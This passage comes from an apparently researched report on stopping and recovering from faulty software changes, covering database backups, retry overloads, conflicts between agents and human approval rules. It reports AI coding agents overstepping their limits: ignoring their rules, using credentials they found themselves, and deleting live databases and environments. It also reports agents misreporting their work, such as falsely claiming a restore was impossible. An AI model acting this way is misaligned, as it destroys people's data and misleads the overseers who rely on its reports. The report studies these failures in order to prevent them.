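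Crane blamed Cursor for an agent that ignored its rules, and blamed Railway even more, for the powerful token, the missing confirmation and the location of the backups. According to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, some critics thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access, but Crane replied that the agent had found the token by itself. Cooper said a "rogue customer AI" had used an old command that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions.

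Crane also claimed that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab disagrees, but he accepts that customers could easily create a broad one without realising it. Other customers also wished for narrower tokens when sungkhum asked about the incident on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, so the existing ones were evidently not obvious. Those might not have been narrow enough either, because most of the types that Abdelwahab lists limit access by project or environment rather than by action. A token for managing the live service's domains could perhaps still have deleted its database.

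Railway had received a warning eleven days earlier, when another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. PocketOS may therefore have recovered partly because Crane's post attracted attention, which other customers can't count on.

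### Two other deleted databases

Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025. According to Vanlightly, a code freeze was in force, so nobody was supposed to change anything, but the freeze was only an instruction and nothing in the system enforced it. Lemkin could restore the data because Replit's checkpoints survived, although the agent had falsely claimed that this was impossible. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that Replit's spokesperson blamed a hallucination for the claim and said the company had since made the agent consult Replit's documentation before answering. At PocketOS, the control panel gave a similarly false impression, so both owners had reason to think they had no good copy of their data when they did.

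A third case, from July 2026, rests on one developer's Reddit post, summarised in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to run a comparison that needs a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds from the project's migration scripts. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address instead of a shadow database's.

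Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated migration scripts did not include them. The developer recovered part of the data from backups and other sources and had to rebuild the rest. A separate test database, with credentials that could not reach the live one, would have prevented the loss. A list of forbidden commands might not have, because a comparison command sounds harmless and could have been left off the list.

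Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such losses are failures of tools rather than agents. He was writing for Prisma, which was promoting a new version at the time, but the July case partly supports him because the tool emptied a database of real users without detecting that it was live.

### What 547 reported failures show

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for failures like these on a larger scale. They collected 16,586 problem reports users had filed on the code-hosting site GitHub about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which reports might describe a safety failure in ordinary use, which left 789. Three people read those and confirmed 547.

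In 134 of the 547 reports, an agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without permission. Some form of data loss occurred in 170, and the researchers rated 326 (60%) as high or critical in severity. More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration, which are similar to the tasks of an incident-response agent. In 86 reports, the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. One agent reported that it had reverted a configuration file when its changes were still there. After a deletion, a team should therefore check the data itself, whether the agent reports it safe or lost.

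The study shows that these failures happen in everyday work, without an attacker, and that researchers had neglected some of them. None of the 185 papers that Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed covered destructive operations. But the study can't show how often agents fail, because the 547 cases are 3.3% of the problem reports, not of all tasks, and nobody counted the tasks that went well. Users are more likely to report a lost database than a small mistake, and may never notice some failures.

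The 65% figure has a similar weakness, because it doesn't account for how often people ask agents to do bug fixing and setup. These tasks are no riskier than others if they make up 65% of requests, but more than four times as likely to go wrong if they make up 30%.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) avoids some of this bias by starting from 20,574 working sessions instead of complaints. Among the episodes in which an agent departed from what its user wanted, the agent went beyond the request in 10.2% and made an operational error, such as using a wrong file path, in 2.9%. By comparison, destructive operations made up 24% of the GitHub failures. The categories aren't the same, but one would expect a gap in this direction if people mainly report the worst cases.

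### Copies outside the agent's reach

The best protection is to keep backups in a separate account, with credentials that nobody stores on a machine where agents work. The backup account can fetch copies from the live system with read-only permission. The live system then needs no access to the copies, so even an agent that controls the entire live system can't delete them.

Accounts with the same provider can still fail together. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). Replication between regions did not prevent the loss, but a backup with another company saved the data. In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account, which took Railway offline. A customer with copies only at Railway would have had to wait for it to come back.

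Replication keeps a second database up to date by repeating every write. This helps when a disk breaks, but the second database repeats a mistaken deletion too, usually within seconds.

A company can also give each copy an expiry date, before which the storage service blocks anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting it. Copies have to be kept for longer than the company might take to notice damage. If copies last 30 days and a patch corrupts records for 40 days before anybody finds out, every remaining copy contains corrupted records. Longer periods cost more and make it harder to erase personal data when a customer asks. An agent could also break the job that makes new copies, so a separate system should raise an alarm when a copy is missing or unusually small.

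### Delay and confirmation

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway held deletions made through its control panel for 48 hours and e-mailed the customer a link to cancel them. After the incident, it applied the same delay to deletion commands from programs and to the deletion of backups. Removing a service's volume still takes the service down, but the owner can restore the volume quickly.

A two-day delay may be too short, because if an agent deletes a little-used archive at four on a Friday afternoon, the data is gone by four on Sunday, before anybody returns to work. The agent's credentials must also not allow it to shorten the delay. A delay on deleting volumes would not have helped in the July case, because Prisma emptied the tables and left the database in place.

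The service that carries out the command has to require confirmation, since the agents at PocketOS and Replit both broke their instructions. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or e-mail. An agent can type a name, so the message is safer, as long as the agent can't read it. The message should also describe what will be deleted, for example "live payments database, last used three seconds ago". A person who sees only a volume's ID could easily make the same wrong guess as the agent.

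Since version 6.15, Prisma has refused its most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person consents, according to Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*. This is useful, but it only works if Prisma recognises the agent. Prisma considers such checks insufficient and wants systems in which nobody can start the catastrophic action. Denying the agent's database account permission to delete data, as for migrations, is a simple step in that direction. The agent could still write wrong values into every row, so the company would still need backups.

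### How much recent data can be lost

The recovery point is how much recent data a company may lose, usually measured as the time between the last usable copy and the failure. It is separate from recovery time, because a company could be back online in ten minutes but with data from yesterday.

Suppose the payment service stores customers' saved cards in a database that receives 100 writes a second. If the last copy is five hours old when an agent deletes the database, the company loses

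*100 × 3,600 × 5 = 1,800,000 writes*

Hourly copies would reduce the greatest loss to 360,000 writes, but copying a large database every hour is slow and expensive. A continuous log can reduce the loss much further. The database adds each write to the log as it happens, and a program sends new entries to the backup account. If they arrive within five seconds, a sudden deletion loses at most about 500 writes. To recover, engineers restore the five-hour-old copy and apply the 1.8 million logged writes in order. Applying them takes six minutes at 5,000 writes a second. The log has to be stored away from the database's own volume, or a command like the one at PocketOS will delete both.

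The database logs mistaken commands the same way it logs intended ones. If the agent empties a table at 15:00:00, engineers should apply the log only up to 14:59:59, because applying all of it would empty the table again.

Stopping early works less well when good and bad writes are mixed. If a faulty patch runs from 10:00 to 10:20 and gets 1% of writes wrong, the log gains 118,800 good writes and 1,200 bad ones. Stopping at 10:00 discards all of them, including the good ones. Engineers can instead restore the 10:00 version beside the live database and use it to find and correct the bad records. If the service saved users' requests, Brown and Patterson's replay is another option.

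The table shows how four safeguards would cope with different mistakes.

| Safeguard | Agent deletes the volume | Agent empties the tables | Patch writes wrong amounts for a week | Provider closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay on deleting volumes | Full recovery if somebody notices in time | No help | No help | No help |
| Replica with the same provider | Helps if the deletion doesn't reach it | No help | No help | No help |
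| Locked daily copies with another provider, kept for 30 days | Loses up to a day | Loses up to a day | Correct older records, but the week's good writes need separating | Loses up to a day |
| The same copies plus a continuous log | Loses seconds | Loses seconds if engineers stop the log in time | As above, with a full history of the changes | Loses seconds |

### Practising the restore

A company learns whether its backups work only by restoring one. In a realistic drill, engineers assume that the main account and its credentials are gone. They restore the newest copy into an empty account, apply the log, start the service, and compare the number and total value of the payments with the live records. They also time the whole process. Copying two terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours, compared with six minutes to apply the log, so a team that had timed only the log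 would badly underestimate its recovery time.

The drill should also include finding the backups and contacting the provider. Crane was still waiting for an answer after 30 hours, but the restoration itself took only 30 minutes. Before an emergency, a customer can ask the provider whether it keeps disaster backups, how old they might be and who can authorise their use.

An agent can help find the right copy, but the database mistakes in the tests by Gao and colleagues are a reason not to let it improvise the restore. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should use a fixed script for critical tasks such as updating a database. The script can use its own credentials, follow known steps and save the original state so that somebody can reverse the change. A restore script should first copy whatever remains of the damaged database and its log, so that a failed attempt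 doesn't make things worse.

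## Why do stopping and recovery get harder at scale?

A team that has practised restoring one database may still struggle when thousands of machines fail together. The tools it needs may depend on the machines that failed, and bringing everything back at once can cause a second outage. Engineers and agents may already have built other changes on top of the faulty change, and several agents may be trying to repair the same system.

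### When the fault blocks the repair

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows computers for attacks. The file was for detecting new attack techniques. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software let it through, and Windows crashed when the sensor loaded it. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that first connected after the withdrawal were not affected.

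Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. More than 8 million of them went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A computer that crashes every time it starts usually can't stay connected long enough to download a correction, so somebody has to repair it by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July, nearly six days after the release, and about 99% by 29 July. These figures include sensors on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in service by 24 July was probably lower.

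A correction sent over a network reaches 10,000 computers almost as quickly as 100, but the time for manual repairs grows with the number of computers. At 15 minutes per repair, 50 technicians would need 100 hours to fix 20,000 crashed computers. An AI agent that reaches the computers only through the network can't speed up these repairs much.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The detection files did not go through those stages. The company has since promised staged releases for them, along with tests of rollback. Staging would limit how many computers need manual repair. A computer can also protect itself:

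1. Before loading a new file, the program writes a marker to the disk.
2. It loads the file and erases the marker after running normally for five minutes.
3. If the computer crashes first, the marker is still there at the next start, and the program loads the previous file.

This works without a network or a technician, as long as the code that reads the marker runs before the code that crashes. With security software, an attacker who can crash the computer could use this feature to restore an outdated file.

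During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, a command intended to measure spare capacity disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from each other (Facebook, 2021). An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

The fault then spread to DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries, and each stops announcing itself to the internet if it can't reach the data centres. This rule is sensible when one site loses its connection, because the others take over. This time every site lost its connection and stopped announcing itself, so nobody outside could find Facebook's servers even though the DNS servers were still running.

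Many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate also relied on DNS, and the separate emergency network was down too. Engineers had to go to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them. Facebook still considers the security worth the delay, because it helps every day and outages like this should be rare.

Like a kill switch, a recovery route should not depend on the system it repairs. A team can list everything its engineers and agents use during an incident, such as logins, DNS, chat, monitoring and the release system, then switch off each one in a drill. For an incident-response agent, the list has to include the model service. If the model runs in the same cloud region as the service the agent is repairing, a regional outage stops both. The recovery route also needs its own strong protection, because attackers could use it.

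### When recovery overloads the system

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 lasted longest where the recovery caused a new problem. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces Google's report. Requests to Google's cloud services pass through Service Control, a program that checks permissions and usage limits. Google added a new check on 29 May and released the code region by region. But the code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy, and none arrived during the release.

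At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered Google's databases, which copied it worldwide within seconds. New code in Service Control could not handle the blanks, so the service crashed repeatedly in every region. Releasing that code in stages had protected customers from faults in the parts that ran during the release, but the data that triggered this fault went everywhere at once.

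Engineers had given the new check an emergency switch, which Google calls a red button, but no feature flag. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) finds this puzzling, because such buttons often rely on feature flags. A flag would have let Google enable the check for its own projects first and then one region at a time. Google believes this would have exposed the fault before it reached customers, whereas the red button could only limit the damage afterwards.

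Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, had the red button ready after about 25, and finished applying it within 40. Smaller regions began to recover, but in larger ones, such as us-central1, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database that held the policies. Engineers slowed the restarts and sent some of the traffic to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to about two hours and 40 minutes. Google's status page was also down, so the company's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

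Retries can keep an overload going even after everything has restarted. Suppose the payment service usually receives 10,000 requests a second and can handle 15,000. A bad patch slows it down, so customers' apps give up on each request after ten seconds and retry it up to three times. Each request can become four, so the load can reach 40,000 a second.

The team then rolls back the patch, and the servers return to full speed. But they can answer only 15,000 of the 40,000 requests, so the queue remains long. By the time a server answers a request, the app has given up on it and sent another. Nearly all the servers' work is therefore useless, and the failures produce more retries. Engineers call this a metastable failure, because the overload continues after its original cause has gone.

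If *λ* is the number of new requests a second, *r* the number of retries for each, and *C* the capacity, an overload of this kind can sustain itself when

*λ × (1 + r) > C*

In this example one retry per request would be enough, because it doubles the load to 20,000. If software instead limits retries to 10% of new requests, the load can't exceed 11,000, and the servers catch up. Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If the app, a gateway and the payment service each make up to four attempts, one payment can produce 64 database queries.

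In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues simulated a server that handles ten requests a second on average and normally receives 9.5. Requests time out after nine seconds, and clients retry them three times. A surge raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds. The server was still stuck 600 seconds after the surge ended, with a queue of about 100 requests. At ten a second, a new request behind that queue waits about ten seconds, so it times out and the client retries it. Without retries the queue would have drained by itself, because the normal load was below capacity.

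When the researchers reduced new requests to eight a second, the simulated server recovered quickly. This mild reduction probably worked because the waiting time was so close to the limit. With a much longer queue, nearly every request would time out, and the payment service might have to accept fewer than 3,750 new requests a second to have capacity for four attempts at each.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that cutting the number of customers' requests treats the symptom. The cause, in their model, is that the server wastes its capacity on retries of requests it has already answered. Making clients wait longer after each failure before retrying removes the problem but delays some customers. Serving original requests before retries can also remove it, without that delay, but the software must be able to tell the two apart,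 so engineers have to build this in before an emergency.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. The study also classified at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade as metastable. Engineers' errors triggered about 45% of the 22 failures, and surges in load triggered about 35%. A faulty emergency change could plausibly trigger a metastable failure too.

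AWS had another such failure in October 2025, after a DNS fault cut off access to its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the system managing its physical servers keeps a lease on each one and could not renew the leases without DynamoDB. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to re-establish leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that attempts timed out and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues, and all the leases were back by 5:28. Restoring the leases took about three hours, longer than the database fault itself.

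Some new virtual servers then entered service before their network settings arrived, so their health checks alternately failed and passed. Automatic failover removed healthy capacity as a result, much as Facebook's DNS sites had withdrawn themselves. Engineers switched off the failover, and AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way.

One remedy is load shedding, in which a system refuses some requests so it can answer the rest in time. The payment service could first drop requests whose senders have stopped waiting, then retries, then less urgent requests such as views of past payments. Refusing a request has to take far less work than answering it, or the refusals could overload the service too. The team also has to raise the limit on accepted requests gradually as the queue clears.

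Staggered restarts prevent the kind of surge Google had. Suppose each of the 1,000 payment servers makes 200 database reads when it starts, and the database can handle 5,000 reads a second. If all the servers start together, their 200,000 reads take at least 40 seconds. If each server gives up and restarts after ten seconds, most will never finish. Starting 20 servers a second keeps the database at 4,000 reads a second, and the whole fleet is up in just over 50 seconds. Software can also spread out its retries by waiting a random time of up to one second, then up to two, then up to four, and so on. Engineers call this randomised exponential backoff, and Google's software lacked it.

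Another reason Facebook brought its services back gradually in 2021 was that power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems. Engineers had rehearsed for this in "storm drills", in which they took whole data centres or regions offline. Google Cloud (2026) also returned traffic in stages after an outage on 20 August 2026, in which retries had added to congestion on a damaged network. Some services needed longer to clear locks and work through their backlogs.

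An overload can also make a correct repair look like a failed one. After the payment team rolls back the patch, the failure rate may stay high or rise as the queue grows. An agent that judges each repair by the symptoms, as Stratus does, might then reinstall the bad patch. The agent should check the queue length and the share of traffic made up of retries before deciding that a rollback has failed.

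### When later changes depend on the faulty one

A team can cleanly revert a faulty change only if no later change depends on it. For example, if an agent's emergency patch adds a function for formatting amounts and a later change uses that function to print receipts, removing the patch breaks receipt printing.

If each later change has a 5% chance of depending on the faulty one, and the chances are independent, the probability of a clean revert after *n* changes is

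*0.95ⁿ*

The figure is 54% after 12 changes and 0.2% after 120. A company that makes 500 evenly spaced changes a day reaches 12 in about 35 minutes and 120 in less than six hours. AI agents can increase the number of changes without helping anyone notice a slow fault sooner, such as occasional wrong amounts in the ledger.

The 5% is invented, and independence is a strong assumption because dependent changes often come from the same project. The 120 changes might instead belong to ten projects, each with a 5% chance that all its changes depend on the faulty one and a 95% chance that none do. The probability of a clean revert would then be 60%. A company can't assume that its own changes cluster this neatly, but the 0.2% figure may be far too pessimistic.

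Version-control software, which records every change to the code, flags some dependencies between changes when they edit the same lines. It can't detect that a later change relies on a new meaning of an old setting, as with the reused flag at Knight Capital, so a revert can go through without a warning and still break the service. After every release, a team could have software try removing each recent emergency change in a test environment, run the tests, and raise an alarm if the removal no longer works. Engineers could then deal with one new dependency rather than six.

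A team can also hold back other releases until the emergency change has run safely for a while. This keeps reverting simple but delays good changes, including other security fixes. Alternatively, the team can restore the whole system to its state before the emergency change, but it then loses all 12 or 120 later changes. A feature flag is often better because it can disable the faulty behaviour without removing code that other changes use.

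Reverting is harder still if one change alters both an application and the pipeline that builds, tests and deploys it. If the change breaks the pipeline, the team may be unable to deploy the revert. If it weakens the tests, a passing result is poor evidence that the application works.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examined 26,999 pull requests from two collections of popular open-source projects. The pull requests dated from June and July 2025, and maintainers had merged all of them by the end of August. About 4.5% of the pull requests by AI agents changed both application code and deployment infrastructure, compared with 3.3% of those by people. More than 70% of the agents' combined changes altered the pipeline.

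The researchers then matched combined changes with application-only changes of similar size and type. In these groups, 43% of the agents' combined changes in one collection and 56% in the other merged without any recorded comment or review from another person, typically in about half an hour. For people's combined changes, the figure was 19%. Agents' application-only changes also often went unreviewed (47% and 43%), so the gap seems to have more to do with who wrote a change than with whether it touched infrastructure.

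When people reviewed the agents' combined changes, merging took a median of 50 hours in one collection and 16 in the other. In the larger collection, combined changes overall took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, compared with 3.5 for similar application-only changes. The smaller collection showed no significant difference, but it had only 80 matched pairs.

Soualhi and Suleiman did not follow the changes into live service, so their study can't show how often combined changes cause outages or block reverts. The agents also dated from mid-2025, and companies may review their private code more strictly. Even so, requiring agents to submit pipeline changes separately from other changes would make either easier to revert. The researchers also recommend that projects block automatic merging of infrastructure changes and require approval from a person other than the author. This gives human reviewers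 more work, but only for a small share of changes.

### When agents undo each other's work

Suppose one agent keeps the payment service available and another keeps it secure. The first detects double charges and rolls back the emergency patch. The second finds the security hole open again and reinstalls the patch. Each agent is doing its job correctly, but together they could restart 1,000 servers every few minutes without fixing anything.

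Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a general pattern in which components that recover well on their own disturb each other, so that each one's attempt to stabilise itself can set off another's. In one incident, at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Testing each agent separately would probably not reveal this fault.

The DynamoDB outage of October 2025 began with a conflict between two automated programs, neither of which AWS describes as an AI agent. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote plans that listed which machines should receive traffic. Three others, called Enactors, applied these plans to DNS independently, so that the service could survive the loss of one. The conflict went as follows:

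1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the newer plan. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor started a routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one that was now in use.

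The main address then pointed to no servers, and the damaged records prevented every Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers had to repair the records by hand, and restoring all the DNS information took more than two and a half hours. AWS switched off both kinds of program worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

The first Enactor wrongly relied on a check of the plan that it had made much earlier. A safer system compares plan numbers at the moment of writing. If plan 150 is in use, the DNS system rejects plan 100, even if an Enactor approved it earlier. The clean-up program should also never delete a plan in use. AI agents need the same protection, because an agent may spend several minutes reasoning about a system while others change it.

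A lock prevents some of these conflicts by letting only one agent change a resource at a time. Before editing the payment database's settings, an agent takes the lock, and others wait until it finishes. This waiting limits how much extra agents can speed up repairs. If every repair needs the same lock for 30% of its duration, even 100 agents can finish repairs only about 3.3 times as fast as one.

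Locks also need an expiry time, or an agent that crashes while holding one would block the others. But an agent that merely pauses may resume after its lock has expired and overwrite another agent's work, much as the first Enactor did. To prevent this, the system can number each lock in sequence and reject commands with a lower number than the latest it has seen. Two agents can also block each other if each holds a lock the other needs, for example when one has locked the database and the other the firewall. Making all agents take locks in the same order prevents this.

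A change queue handles whole changes rather than single resources. Agents submit their changes, and the release system tests and applies them one at a time, each on top of the one before. If 20 agents submit changes together and each takes five minutes, the last one waits 95 minutes. Splitting them evenly into four queues for unrelated services would cut this to 20 minutes, but engineers might be wrong about which services are unrelated. The team can let an urgent repair go first, but the system then has to test the waiting changes again.

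Ownership assigns each resource to one agent, and only that agent's credentials allow changes to it. Agents with different resources can work at the same time, so this is often the fastest arrangement for simple faults. It is slower when a fault involves resources with different owners. If a firewall rule is blocking the database, for example, the database agent has to get the firewall agent to change it. The team also needs a substitute in case an owner fails. During a serious emergency, it may be simplest to let one agent make changes while the others only investigate, which would also satisfy the single-writer assumption in Stratus's safety proof.

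Even agents that each manage only one server can cause harm together. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) studies a service with many copies, each with its own agent that decides when to restart it. The agents are planning algorithms rather than language models. They receive only imperfect alerts, and the service breaks if about half the copies are faulty or restarting at once. The paper compares the agents with a simple rule that restarts a copy when it is more than 90% likely to be faulty.

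In simulations where disruption was very costly, agents that decided in turn, each knowing the earlier decisions, had a total cost 42% lower than under the simple rule with 15 copies. But because they decided one at a time, planning took longer as copies were added. Agents that decided in parallel were much faster, but each had to predict what the others would do. With 70 copies, parallel agents that wrongly expected the others to follow the simple rule had a total cost 43% higher than under the rule. Parallel agents with a trained model of the others' choices did better than the rule. When disruption was less costly, coordination mattered much less.

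A team can avoid relying on such predictions by putting a limit outside the agents. The payment service has 1,000 servers that can each handle 15 requests a second, and it needs 667 of them for its normal load of about 10,000 requests a second. The restart system could refuse any restart without a permit and allow at most 200 permits at a time. Some repairs would have to wait, but at least 800 servers would stay up unless some failed for other reasons.

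## Who decides to stop or revert, and what does the law require?

A limit on restarts works automatically, but most stops require human judgement. Somebody has to decide whether to close a payment function or revert a patch before the cause is clear, and a wrong decision can itself cause an outage. Knight Capital's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect their router, so a company should settle in advance who may stop what.

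### Four ways to decide

The delays in this table are rough, and they assume that the switch itself already works.

| Who decides | Delay | False stops | How somebody could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, when a measure crosses a limit | Seconds | Common if the limit is tight | An outsider pushes the measure past the limit |
| The engineer on duty | Minutes | Fewer, because a person can consider the context | One stolen login or one angry employee is enough |
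| Two people together | Several minutes more, especially at night | Fewer still, if the second person really checks | Needs two logins, or a colleague who approves without looking |
| A regulator or other outside authority | Hours or days | Probably rare, but each one affects many companies | Political pressure or false reports |

Suppose the engineer on duty is 80% sure that the payment patch is charging customers twice. As before, a bad patch costs $20,000 a minute, and closing the saved-card function stops the damage but loses $3,000 a minute in sales. Waiting five minutes for a second opinion has an expected cost of 0.8 × 5 × $17,000, or $68,000. Closing the function by mistake for ten minutes would lose $30,000, and the chance of a mistake is 20%, so the expected cost of acting immediately is $6,000. The engineer should therefore act alone. A second opinion would be worth the wait only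 if a mistaken stop cost more than $340,000, for instance because it took nearly two hours to reverse.

One person should therefore be able to order any stop that is narrow and easy to reverse. Restoring an old database over a live one should require two people, because a mistake could destroy good records.

Two-person approval also fails if the second person is asleep. If a company names two approvers, and each has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes, the chance that both do is only 81%. If any two of five such people can approve, the chance that at least two answer in time is above 99.9%. These figures assume that whether one person answers doesn't depend on whether the others do, which won't be true if the outage has also taken down the system that calls them.

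### When an attacker sets off the switch

An attacker may not need a login to set off an automatic trigger. Suppose the payment service closes a function whenever more than 1% of requests fail, and ten of its 10,000 requests a second normally fail. An attacker who sends another 91 requests a second that are bound to fail, such as payments from expired cards, can push the rate past 1% and close the function for everyone. If the trigger reverts the latest patch instead, the attacker can use it to restore the vulnerable version.

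An attacker has more difficulty triggering a false stop during a canary release, because the attacker's requests usually reach the comparison group too. After the full release, no comparison group remains. The team can then count affected customers instead of failed requests, so that 91 failures from one account count once. It can also let the trigger act once automatically and require a person's approval for any further stop within the hour.

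An agent with authority to stop software gives attackers another way to disrupt it. An attacker could file fifty false support tickets about double charges, and an agent that acted on them alone might shut down the payment function. The agent should have to confirm the charges in the ledger first.

### Emergency access

Sometimes the normal approval system is down, or nobody who can approve is available. Many companies keep an emergency route for this, often called break-glass access after the fire alarms behind a pane of glass. A careful version works like this:

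1. An engineer opens the emergency account with a separate physical key and enters a reason.
2. The system immediately alerts the security team, which can end the session.
3. The account works for one hour, and only for actions that the company chose in advance.
4. A separate system records every command, and the emergency account cannot edit the record.
5. The next day, somebody else compares the commands with the stated reason, removes any leftover permissions and replaces the credentials.

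The review deters employees from misusing the account, but it does little to deter a thief who expects to be gone the next day. The immediate alert protects better against theft. An agent should not hold the key, because there is little reason to expect a later review to deter it. The review also helps the company spot a slow approval process, which it should fix if engineers are using the emergency account every week.

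Rehearsals show whether these arrangements work under pressure. An unannounced drill at three in the morning measures the time from the alarm to the stop, including the time to find the key. Some drills should use a false alarm, so that engineers also practise deciding not to stop and reopening a function they closed by mistake. Cloudflare's drill with more than 200 people tested its emergency routes, but a company also needs to know whether a junior engineer would feel able to use them.

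### Amazon's disputed incidents

Amazon's recent outages show how an agent can get an engineer's authority without a second person's check. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers used, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* adds that, according to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers would normally have got a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

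Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief, affected only AWS Cost Explorer (which shows customers their cloud spending) in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". The Financial Times also described a second outage involving a different AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false".

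The accounts differ on the scale of the incident and AI's part in it, but both describe an agent acting with too much access. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which would be sensible whichever account is right.

Several outages then hit Amazon's online shop in early 2026. During a six-hour outage in March, customers could not complete purchases. A faulty code deployment reportedly caused it (TechRadar, *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*). Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note seen by the Financial Times. The note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (2026) says CNBC reported that the reference to AI was deleted before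 the meeting to discuss the note.

Amazon says that only one of the outages discussed at the meeting involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But Nolan also quotes an Amazon statement that the cause "was unrelated to AI", and that the company's systems had let a user error spread too far. The two statements are consistent only if Amazon counts the engineer's decision as the cause and the tool's advice as incidental.

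Accounts of the new approvals differ too. According to Ars Technica's headline, senior engineers will sign off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers need no such approval. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, with two reviews and written documentation before each deployment. Amazon's statement and NDTV's report could both be true if the reset covers every change to those systems, whether or not AI was used. A general rule is also easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted changes. It would cover the engineer who followed the tool's advice, although a reviewer who read only the code might have missed the outdated information behind that advice.

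### More changes and thinner review

A rule that requires two reviews works only if reviewers have enough time to read the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month each, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

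Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some decline. Their measures miss incidents and defects that nobody reverted, and the company may have used its "created by AI" label more often for safer changes.

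The arithmetic gives a further reason for caution. If *f* is the share of changes that are faulty, and *s* is the share of those that somebody notices and reverts, the revert rate is roughly

*f × s*

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 2% are faulty, and reverts half of the faulty ones. It reverts ten changes and leaves ten faults in place. If it later makes 3,100 changes a month, of which 4% are faulty, and its busier staff notice and revert only a quarter of the faulty ones, the revert rate is still 1%, but the number of faults left in place rises from ten to 93. These inputs are invented, and nothing in the study shows that this happened, but a flat revert rate can't distinguish the two cases. Even if the fault rate and the share of faults reverted had stayed the same, three times as many changes would mean three times as many faults. The revert rate also doesn't measure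 how serious the faults are, since a revert that ends a six-hour outage counts the same as one that fixes a typo.

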